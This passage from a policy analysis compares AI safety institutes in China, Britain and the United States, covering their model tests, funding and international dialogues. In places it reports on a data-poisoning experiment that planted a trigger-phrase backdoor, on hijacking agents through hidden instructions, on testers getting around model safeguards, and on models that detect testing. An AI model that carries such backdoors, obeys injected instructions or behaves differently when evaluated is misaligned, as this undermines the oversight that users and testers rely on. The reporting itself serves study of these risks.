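*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents Zeng's main contribution of this kind, a set of safety tests. Triolo says the tests extend to agents that act on their own, scientific uses of AI, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. All but one of the paper's authors list an affiliation with Zeng's institute, and many also list the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a member of CnAISDA. So Zeng's institute, which stayed outside the association, shares staff with one of its members.

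Zeng's group gave catastrophic risk lower priority when it worked with a wider set of partners. His institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which the institute also helped to write. The contributors included CAICT, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They named crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They thought catastrophic and existential risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that too little was known about what might trigger them.

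Even so, the report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. This is similar to what the scientists asked for in Venice. The group also used 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

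CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests a broader range of products. Companies register their products for testing and can receive certificates. The 2026 round has five categories, and Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter highlights tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones and automated security agents. None of the tests he highlights is about weapons or loss of control, though he chose the ones that interested him.

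CAICT's results so far show some attention to serious misuse. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Ding noted that most of the results were anonymous, so customers could not tell which two models were rated high-risk. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. In a separate accuracy test, all 15 models made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, as Ding found in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

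The regulators who read these results care most about content. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the first part of the article with Triolo, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that biological and chemical misuse gets comparatively little attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models had weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

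An institute in this setting can study severe risks more easily when the same test also serves an official priority. Tests for cyberattack risks do, because regulators, companies and foreign laboratories all worry about cyberattacks. Tests for deception are harder to justify to a regulator whose rules concern what a chatbot tells the public.

### Britain's tests, tools and grants

The UK AISI has had its widest influence through Inspect, a software framework for testing models that it released free of charge in 2024. Both the Shanghai laboratory and CAISI now use it. A shared framework makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test, but teams can still disagree about what to ask the model and which score should cause alarm.

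The British institute also publishes its own results. By December 2025, when it published a report on trends in frontier AI, it had tested more than 30 systems, but it gave most of the results without naming the models. On its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, models' success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, though this was getting harder. They needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

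Some of its research aims to make models safer. In August 2025 its staff and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained models of about seven billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Training the models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, as an attacker might, restored little of the missing knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite the paper on this work in their framework, along with two British analyses of open-weight models and a NIST paper on monitoring AI after release. A Chinese company thus uses technical research by the British and American governments.

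The UK AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of up to £1 million each. An earlier programme on society-wide risks had £8.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the partners in the Alignment Project, and the UK AISI tests both companies' models. The partnership gives the companies another connection to the office that judges them, although grant recipients are at some distance from those tests.

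The Alan Turing Institute does less of this kind of testing. It runs the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory to help companies and others take part in writing standards. Its security research centre studies how people use AI in crime and election campaigns. In October 2025, Turing researchers, the UK AISI and Anthropic published an experiment on poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the text that a model learns from. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had learned from far more text.

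That experiment brought together a charity, a government office and a company that the office tests. Many people in Britain move between such bodies, which is one reason Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes the country as gaining influence through its safety "ecosystem". This movement also makes it hard to tell which institute's money or mandate produced a given result.

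### CAISI and Chinese models

CAISI's best-known public assessments all concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. Before it was renamed in 2025, the office published draft guidelines that applied to any developer, according to NIST, and tested American models jointly with the UK AISI.

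CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful example because it sets out its methods in detail. It judged that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's main model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June. The model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched a model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

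GLM-5.2 looked weaker on CAISI's private tests than on public ones. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 61. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test, whose questions the developer could not have seen in advance. This is a good argument for keeping some test questions secret, although outsiders then have to trust CAISI's scoring.

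The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, where CAISI stated no bad purpose. CAISI reported just as plainly that the model resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in emails or documents.

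The setup of CAISI's safeguard tests works against the Chinese model. CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including the companies' extra filters. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its service, and said that tests of the service could give different results. The choice is defensible because a criminal can download the model too, but the scores don't show how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

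National competition affects what CAISI measures as well as whose models it tests. The 2025 assessment of DeepSeek counted how often models repeated what CAISI called inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as American ones. Chinese regulators also test models for political content, but with the opposite idea of which answers are correct. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on political narratives, but its charts still compare the best American and Chinese models over time.

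### Three tests of biological misuse

Every side lists biological misuse as a severe risk, and institutes in all three countries have tested for it. Their methods differ so much that their scores can't be compared on one scale.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | UK AISI, 2024 | CAISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measured | Knowledge, help with laboratory problems, and refusals | Expert knowledge and resistance to attempts to get around safeguards | Willingness to answer sensitive questions, and amount of detail |
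| Material | Public sets of questions | More than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry | Private questions |
| Models | 18, all named | Five, under the names of colours | GLM-5.2 and several others, all named |
| What came out | Scores for each model, settings and proposed warning levels | General findings | Comparisons between models, without the questions |

The Shanghai researchers divided possible attackers into four groups, from novices to "moderately capable groups" with hundreds of researchers, and credited the categories to a 2024 paper by Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same four groups with the same names, so this is much better evidence that a method spread from one country to another than a shared phrase about "catastrophic risk" would be.

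Their first biology test asked whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Human experts caught 38.4 per cent of the planted mistakes on one set of problems and answered 79.0 per cent correctly on another. The laboratory set the warning level at the experts' average error rate across the two sets, 41.3 per cent. A model with a lower error rate would enter the yellow zone.

No model met the threshold, although OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts on the first set and came closest overall, with an average error rate of about 45 per cent. The laboratory warned that its testers had made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, and that some might have met the threshold with better prompting.

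The second test measured both knowledge and refusals. Every model beat the experts on a well-known set of questions about hazardous biology, so those questions no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Even a small Alibaba model scored 73.5 per cent, against the experts' 60.5. Refusal rates varied far more, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refusing 96 per cent of a set of sophisticated harmful requests and DeepSeek-V3 refusing 13 per cent.

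The laboratory then averaged four numbers for each model: its error rates on two tests of knowledge and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A model scoring below 55 is in the yellow zone. A model that answered every question correctly and refused every harmful request would therefore score 50 and get a warning. This could be sensible caution for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. But it makes the score hard to interpret, because wrong answers on the knowledge tests raise it. On the published figures, only two models are on the safe side, Claude 4 Sonnet and the smallest of Meta's Llama models, which got there partly by answering more questions wrong.

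In May 2024 the UK AISI reported on tests of five models from companies it did not name. It found that several could answer its questions about as well as people with a PhD, and that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five. It later moved on to tests with people, which are slower and more expensive but closer to the real danger. In its 2025 report, it said that novices with help from AI were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as novices who had only the internet.

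The Shanghai researchers agreed that studies with people would be the most direct measure, but used automatic tests as a substitute. They pointed out that some earlier studies had found that AI gave people no significant benefit over the internet, even when the models did well on the test questions. They also complained that they lacked access to more hazardous private test sets, including one on practical virology. This limits how far testing methods can spread, because the most informative questions are often the ones that a government or company is least willing to share, especially with a laboratory in a rival country.

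CAISI ran a narrower test, which measured how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would therefore look dangerous in this test, though it would look harmless in Shanghai's tests of knowledge.

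Still, the Chinese and American institutes both found that several leading Chinese models had weaker safeguards than the best American ones. The Shanghai laboratory, which depends on public money from a Chinese city, published that finding a year before the GLM-5.2 assessment and named DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in its tables.

### Building models and judging them

The Shanghai laboratory trains its own models, including the InternLM family, so it competes with some of the companies it assesses and has an interest in how they score. Its director also leads the AI safety group of the national standards committee, which gives the laboratory some influence over which scores will matter.

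Triolo argues for combining the two jobs. People who train large models learn how a change late in training can weaken a safeguard, and how a model can do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. They also know how to work with a model's internal signals and with versions saved during training. Outside testers, he argues, can't easily learn this by questioning a finished product.

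The British and American offices weaken that argument somewhat. Neither sells a competing model, and both have tested advanced systems competently. They recruit people who learned the skills at companies, such as CAISI's Paul Christiano, and companies sometimes give them access that the public doesn't have. CAISI tested the abilities of American models using versions with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. Countries with fewer experienced researchers, or with companies that won't cooperate, may find it harder to separate the two jobs.

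Triolo describes the Shanghai laboratory as a developer, a government-supported institution, a commercial operation and a possible evaluator of other developers' models. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

The laboratory tested none of its own models in either round. This avoided a conflict of interest, but the published results omit the models it could have examined most closely, including their training data and internal signals. An outside team could fill this gap by running the same tests on InternLM. It would not need the laboratory's help, since most of the 2025 biology tests use public questions and British software.

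Outsiders can check an institute's results for bias by comparing them with those of a tester that has different interests. Shanghai and CAISI both tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025. The model refused only half of Shanghai's sophisticated biological requests. In CAISI's tests, which used a common technique for getting around safeguards, it complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. The two sets of questions differed, so the figures are not comparable, but both suggest weak safeguards. Shanghai's scores did not always favour one country. On another set of openly harmful biology questions, R1-0528 refused 85 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 42 per cent.

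### Funding and the results nobody sees

Each institute's publications appear to fit its funder's interests, though those interests may not fully explain them. An American government office publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. A Chinese ministry's think tank does not name most of the Chinese companies it tests. The British government wants companies to keep cooperating with it, and its institute reports many results without naming the model's developer.

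CAISI may have chosen Chinese models because of rivalry, because they are easier to get, or both. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, test it and publish the results. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the company's agreement, and the company may ask for confidentiality in return. A series of full CAISI reports on American open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, would make rivalry a less likely explanation, because CAISI doesn't need permission to test those either.

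Published work is better evidence of an institute's freedom when it goes against the funder's apparent interest. For example, Shanghai gave DeepSeek and Alibaba low scores, and CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. These results show that the institutes had some freedom on those occasions, but not how much, because a funder may tolerate criticism of a company's safeguards and still forbid criticism of a ministry.

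Unpublished work is the larger problem. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 2026, so at least one report on a Chinese model still came out, but there is no public list of unpublished reports. The Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 update has no new biology tests, although biology was the area where the laboratory had been least able to rule out danger. The researchers may have had other priorities, too few biologists, or results that they or the city government thought too sensitive to publish.

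## What participants report from international dialogues

Researchers who cannot publish a result may still discuss it in private with foreign colleagues. Institutes in China, Britain, Canada and Singapore now help run several regular meetings where such discussions could happen. Outsiders know about these meetings mostly from people who attended or organised them.

### From invitation to statement

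The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the red lines of 2024, are the best-documented Track 2 meetings on AI. A small nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), now organises them. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes how SAIF's founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, worked on the first dialogue with FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit. SAIF began as a FAR.AI project, and FAR.AI announced its independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

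Heide also helped to write a manual, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published on 31 October 2023, the date of the first dialogue. The three drew on histories of the Pugwash conferences, handbooks for unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement, and acknowledged that they had little experience of such meetings. The manual therefore shows what an organiser intended, and the meetings themselves may have gone differently.

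Organisers begin by choosing whom to invite. In their manual, Guest and colleagues recommend people who are keen to work with others on AI safety and will keep to the rules, most of them with a technical background. No participant formally represents a government. Organisers may withhold some participants' names from the public to protect them from political attacks at home, although the manual does not suggest withholding them from governments. Including a few people from countries other than the United States and China makes the meeting look less like a contest between the two.

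Once the meeting starts, facilitators try to keep it on technical questions, because rivals can work together on those more easily than on foreign policy. If the main group gets stuck, they split it into smaller ones. Participants follow the Chatham House rule, under which they may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The manual also recommends being frank about how little influence each guest may have over their employer. Otherwise, trust suffers when a laboratory does something its scientist argued against at the meeting.

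In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists discussed risks and possible regulation on the first day and agreed their statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Somebody probably arrived with a draft, since two dozen people are unlikely to write such a text from nothing in a day. The organisers don't say who, which matters because the first draft of a joint statement usually determines much of the final text.

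According to the manual, a dialogue's funding affects its reputation. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. SAIF relies on American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues, and Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* lists another grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Neither foundation belongs to a party or a government. A sceptic could still object that Coefficient Giving has long funded research on catastrophic risk from AI, and so has a view on the question under discussion.

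### What the Chinese hosts provided

Guest and colleagues recommended a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. SAIF instead held two of the first four dialogues in China, partnering with BAAI in Beijing in 2024 and with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. It gave up some neutrality in return for things that a foreign charity can't easily arrange for itself.

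Permission is one of them, because since 2017 Chinese law has required a foreign nonprofit without a registered office in the country to run its activities through a Chinese partner, which files the plans with the authorities. The partner may be a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation such as BAAI. The organisers have not described the paperwork, so BAAI's exact part in it is unknown. Chinese guests can also infer from a partner's official backing that they can attend without getting into trouble.

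Access to officials is easier to see. In Venice, where SAIF's partner was the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, the best-known policy guest was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior officials still in office. Shortly before the 2025 World AI Conference, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI, whose chief executive took part in the Shanghai dialogue, thought Hinton had probably raised loss of control with the officials he met, but added that the official summaries did not list the risks they had discussed. The conference, which the government uses to receive famous foreigners, may have helped Hinton get that meeting more than the dialogue did.

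IAPS judged that BAAI had probably contributed more to AI safety by promoting international cooperation than by its research. BAAI's yearly conference had brought Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, to speak to a Chinese audience.

A state-backed host also affects what people can say. Guest and colleagues called BAAI a "quasi-government organization" and expected Chinese participants in general to have closer ties to their government than Americans have to theirs. Those ties might limit what Chinese participants could say, and foreigners would take that into account when listening. The signatures from Shanghai may be an example. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the dialogue, but the list published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety includes two of his researchers and not him. He may have left before the signing,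 but a director who answers to a city government for his laboratory's budget also has more to lose by signing than his staff do.

Contact continues between the dialogues. On 6 March 2026 a SAIF team visited Tsinghua and met people from CnAISDA and CAICT, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). The team presented research on designing an international agreement on extreme risks and checking that countries comply. Four days later SAIF held a workshop for nearly twenty experts at Fudan University in Shanghai. It covered both domestic regulation and international coordination, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), which co-organised it. Such meetings bring SAIF's researchers together with people who work on Chinese standards and tests.

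### The network without China

Governments have a separate forum for their own technical staff, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members take part through offices they have set up or designated, so the meetings are official rather than Track 2.

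The network's most practical work has been joint testing. In a 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. In 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. The testers were studying their own methods as much as the models, because two institutes can't rely on each other's results if they get different scores from what they believe is the same test.

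After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members later met in Seoul and published advice on evaluation. The Trump administration can more easily stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety, though the British announcement attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

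China is still not a member of the network. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members as before, ten months after CnAISDA's launch. India, which also has an AISI, was not on the list either. If the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to join this network, it had not succeeded by then. Chinese researchers can read what the members publish and use British software, but they can't take part in designing the next joint test.

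CAICT has meanwhile looked for partners through the United Nations, where China has a seat. Brookings reports that in July 2026, during a UN agency's AI summit in Geneva, CAICT started an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources for evaluating models. Both groups therefore want common methods, but each is asking other countries to develop them in its own forum.

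### Who makes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report includes China. World leaders asked for the report at Bletchley in 2023, and two government-funded institutes, the UK AISI and Mila, now run its secretariat. Nine of the secretariat's staff for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came from the UK AISI and five from Mila. The British state owns the copyright. Benjamin Prud'homme, one of the five from Mila, also signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai.

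More than thirty people wrote the text and had full discretion over it. Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments could dispute a passage but not veto it, unlike in the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which governments approve line by line.

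China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the senior advisers, and Zeng Yi is listed as an author. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was the only writer who listed a Chinese organisation as her affiliation. Chinese experts therefore had several chances to correct the text but only a small part in drafting it. Because the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, China's nomination suggests that its government wanted to be present but is weak evidence that it accepted the findings.

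The United States withdrew its support from the second edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which the first edition had named, gave no explanation. The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international commitments in general, since it also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. American academics and companies still took part.

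### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore belongs to the AISI network and invites Chinese institutes to its meetings. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries at the Singapore Conference on AI to agree on which safety research mattered most. The conference's paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, builds on Bengio's report and divides the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

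A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The new edition adds a fourth area, on helping society withstand misuse and failures, because the contributors concluded that prevention alone was not enough. They estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and asked for tests of what such models can do after someone deliberately retrains them for harm. They also wanted evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion text lists ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent the least access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

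The list of contributors is more notable than the principles. The steering committee included Zhou Bowen, Tsinghua's Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Yao, who was listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Other contributors included four people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from CAICT, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AISIs and of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. All of them contributed as individuals, so none had to commit their employer. Neither BAAI nor CAISI appears on the list.

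A research agenda is also easy to sign. The text says that agreeing on research priorities puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, and it describes itself as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. A company can support more research on tamper-resistant models without promising to delay the release of a model that anyone can tamper with.

Singapore has also arranged practical work, including a regional red-teaming challenge that tested how well advanced systems handled Asian languages and values. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials, lists China among the participating countries, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several of Singapore's neighbours. The officials name only the country, so their account doesn't establish what part, if any, BAAI played, though it would be a natural Chinese partner for this kind of testing.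 The subject suited a mixed group because testers can show each other a model's stereotypes about Vietnamese or Malay speakers without revealing anything about weapons.

| Meeting place | Who runs it | Chinese institutes' part | US government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | SAIF, with a local partner | Hosts in 2024 and 2025; many signatories | Nobody from CAISI signed the first four statements |
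| AISI network | Ten members, with Britain as coordinator | None | Member |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UK AISI and Mila | Senior advisers; a panel member nominated by China | Commented on drafts, declined to back the result |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Singapore's government, with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute | Four steering committee members and several other contributors | CAISI not listed |
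| CnAISDA's evening session, 2026 | CnAISDA and four co-hosts | Organisers and main speakers | Members of a US conference delegation attended, possibly none of them officials |

None of the first four dialogues formally included both CAISI and a Chinese institute in 2026. Staff from Britain and Singapore attend some dialogues with CAISI and others with Chinese institutes, which gives them an unusual chance to pass on what they hear.

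### CnAISDA's session in July 2026

CnAISDA held its closed session on the evening of 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The more than 70 participants included British, American and Indian guests and members of delegations from the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. They discussed how to assess the risks of frontier models, write safety standards that other countries would recognise, and cooperate across borders.

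Yao opened the session by describing three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own thinking as they rely on AI. He also described his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well an organisation manages safety. Participants also discussed what AI safety institutes should be for, which CnAISDA has not settled for itself.

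The public account comes from one of the co-hosts, the Institute for AI International Governance, so it has the limits of any host's account. It names four Chinese speakers and no foreign guests, and it records no disagreement. Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. The fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to present China to the world. The account also describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. When CnAISDA launched in Paris seventeen months earlier, outsiders could not tell which part of the government backed it.

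The session still shows some development. In Paris the association mostly presented a text, and in 2025 it ran a public plenary with speeches by officials. In 2026 its members discussed tests and rating scales privately with foreigners, which is closer to what other AISIs do when they meet.

### Two accounts of one conference

The Asia Society article by Graylin and colleagues presents very different impressions from two visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese AI companies generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. He said regulators still cared mainly about keeping politically sensitive content out of AI systems. He expected proposals about loss of control to fail and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

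Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference. He now thought China was spreading AI safety work across laboratories, universities, standards bodies and companies, as it does in other strategic technologies, and that foreigners had been asking the wrong question when they kept asking where its AI safety institute was. People from these organizations were now appearing together at workshops and on panels. He said Zhou Bowen presented safety as an engineering problem at every stage of a model's life.

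Much of the difference comes from whom they met. Graylin relied on conversations with laboratory leaders, engineers and contacts close to the regulators, none of whom he named. Triolo had also attended in 2025, so he could compare the two years. He went to panels and closed meetings on safety, spoke on one panel, and drew heavily on the institutes' presentations. A visitor who spends a week with safety institutes will see a lot of safety work, while one who talks to company managers will hear more about chips and customers. Neither writer reports seeing an unpublished test result or watching a regulator make a decision.

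Their sources also had interests of their own. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American restrictions on chips make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have a reason to say it to an American visitor. The admission that safety is only a matter of compliance is more believable, because it makes the companies look bad. The Shanghai laboratory also had good reason to show foreign guests its best work.

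Graylin and Triolo hardly disagree about the institutes themselves. Graylin noted that loss of control was gaining attention in some of them, and Triolo did not claim that they had power over companies. Both accounts are consistent with capable institutes that few companies have to listen to. The accounts conflict over the state. Triolo thought the official meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen to include weapons and loss of control, while Graylin's contacts saw regulators continuing as before. A rule requiring companies to test for those dangers would support Triolo's view more strongly than any number of panels.

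### How much weight testimony can bear

The same problems affect interviews, which supply much of what scholars know about Chinese AI safety. Singer and colleagues spoke to dozens of people about CnAISDA, but people who agree to talk to an American think tank probably already value foreign contact. Officials who think the association is a waste of time have little reason to tell a foreigner. Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to his biography on Carnegie's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives him access that few scholars have but also a stake in believing that such meetings work.

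Confidentiality removes much of the detail readers need. In July 2025 Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. Concordia AI published the names of the hosts and the continents the participants came from, but not what anyone said. Brookings' summary of a private discussion of the 2026 summits gives more detail, reporting that "several" participants took one view and "others" another, but readers can't tell whether the first group were diplomats defending their own meeting.

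Organisers also need to show funders that the meetings are worth paying for. In a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, Gardels compared the Venice dialogue with Pugwash, which he called influential in achieving the treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and missile defence and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Historians still argue about how much Pugwash contributed to the missile defence treaty alone. Ya-Qin Zhang's remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that governments used the IDAIS statements in their policies is also less reliable as evidence because he was one of the convenors.

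The AI dialogues are too recent to have produced memoirs, but memoirs of the Cold War dialogues suggest how to read them when they come. Georgii Arbatov, the institute director who sat on the Palme commission, published his in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and he had good reason to present himself as a long-standing reformer. Memoirs like his are useful for learning who met whom and what an institute was allowed to say, but they are less reliable on who changed whose mind, because the writer usually takes the credit.

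Participants' reports deserve more trust when they go against the participants' own interests or when others can check them. Concordia AI promotes AI safety in China, yet it reported that the number of forums on AI safety and governance had hardly changed, counting 16 at the 2025 conference and 15 the year before. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended side events there, says the Chinese government's delegation kept a low profile even though a vice premier led it, a detail that an official summary would be unlikely to mention.

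### Whether the participants already agreed

A common criticism of these dialogues is that they gather people who already agree. The manual offers some support for this criticism. It recommends inviting both hawks and doves on relations between the United States and China, but makes no similar recommendation about people who doubt that AI is dangerous. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement, and three worked for SAIF itself. Eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had also signed an IDAIS statement. Where the Singapore Consensus and the IDAIS statements agree, it is partly because some of the same people were involved in both.

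Defenders of the choice of guests reasonably argue that a dialogue lasts only a few days, and participants who dispute whether there is a problem would spend that time arguing about it. Repeated meetings also build the trust that people need before they will discuss awkward subjects. Eleven of the Shanghai signatories were new, including two from CAICT and a founder of the AI company StepFun.

They also argue that the people to be persuaded are those who do not attend. Guest and colleagues hoped that a published statement would show each country that the other's experts were worried too. A government or company that expects its rival to ignore safety has a reason to ignore it as well, and the statement might weaken that expectation. This seems right, but it works only if officials believe that the signatories speak for more than themselves, and the manual's own advice was to be honest about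 how little influence some of them have. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention no participant, official or executive who came with doubts and left persuaded.

Former American officials give another reason for talking, one that does not depend on persuading anyone. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that official safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An evening with CnAISDA could do the same. Beijing would gain similar insight into the United States, and a government that sees a dialogue as a source of intelligence has good reason to tell its own experts to say less.

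## What happened when governments changed their demands

When an institute does what its funder wants, it is hard to know whether it agrees or is only obeying. While the British government wanted research on health, climate and security, nobody could tell whether the Alan Turing Institute would have chosen those subjects anyway. The difference is easier to see when the funder's wishes change, because the institute still has the same staff, charter and projects when the new demand arrives. Four such changes came within five months in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March and turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June. In July a British minister told the Turing to concentrate on defence.

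The comparison is weaker if an institute was already moving towards what the minister wanted, or if the minister asked only for what he expected to get. Dates help with the first problem. If managers announced a cut months before the minister wrote to them, his letter did not cause it, unless they already expected the request.

### The Turing before the letter

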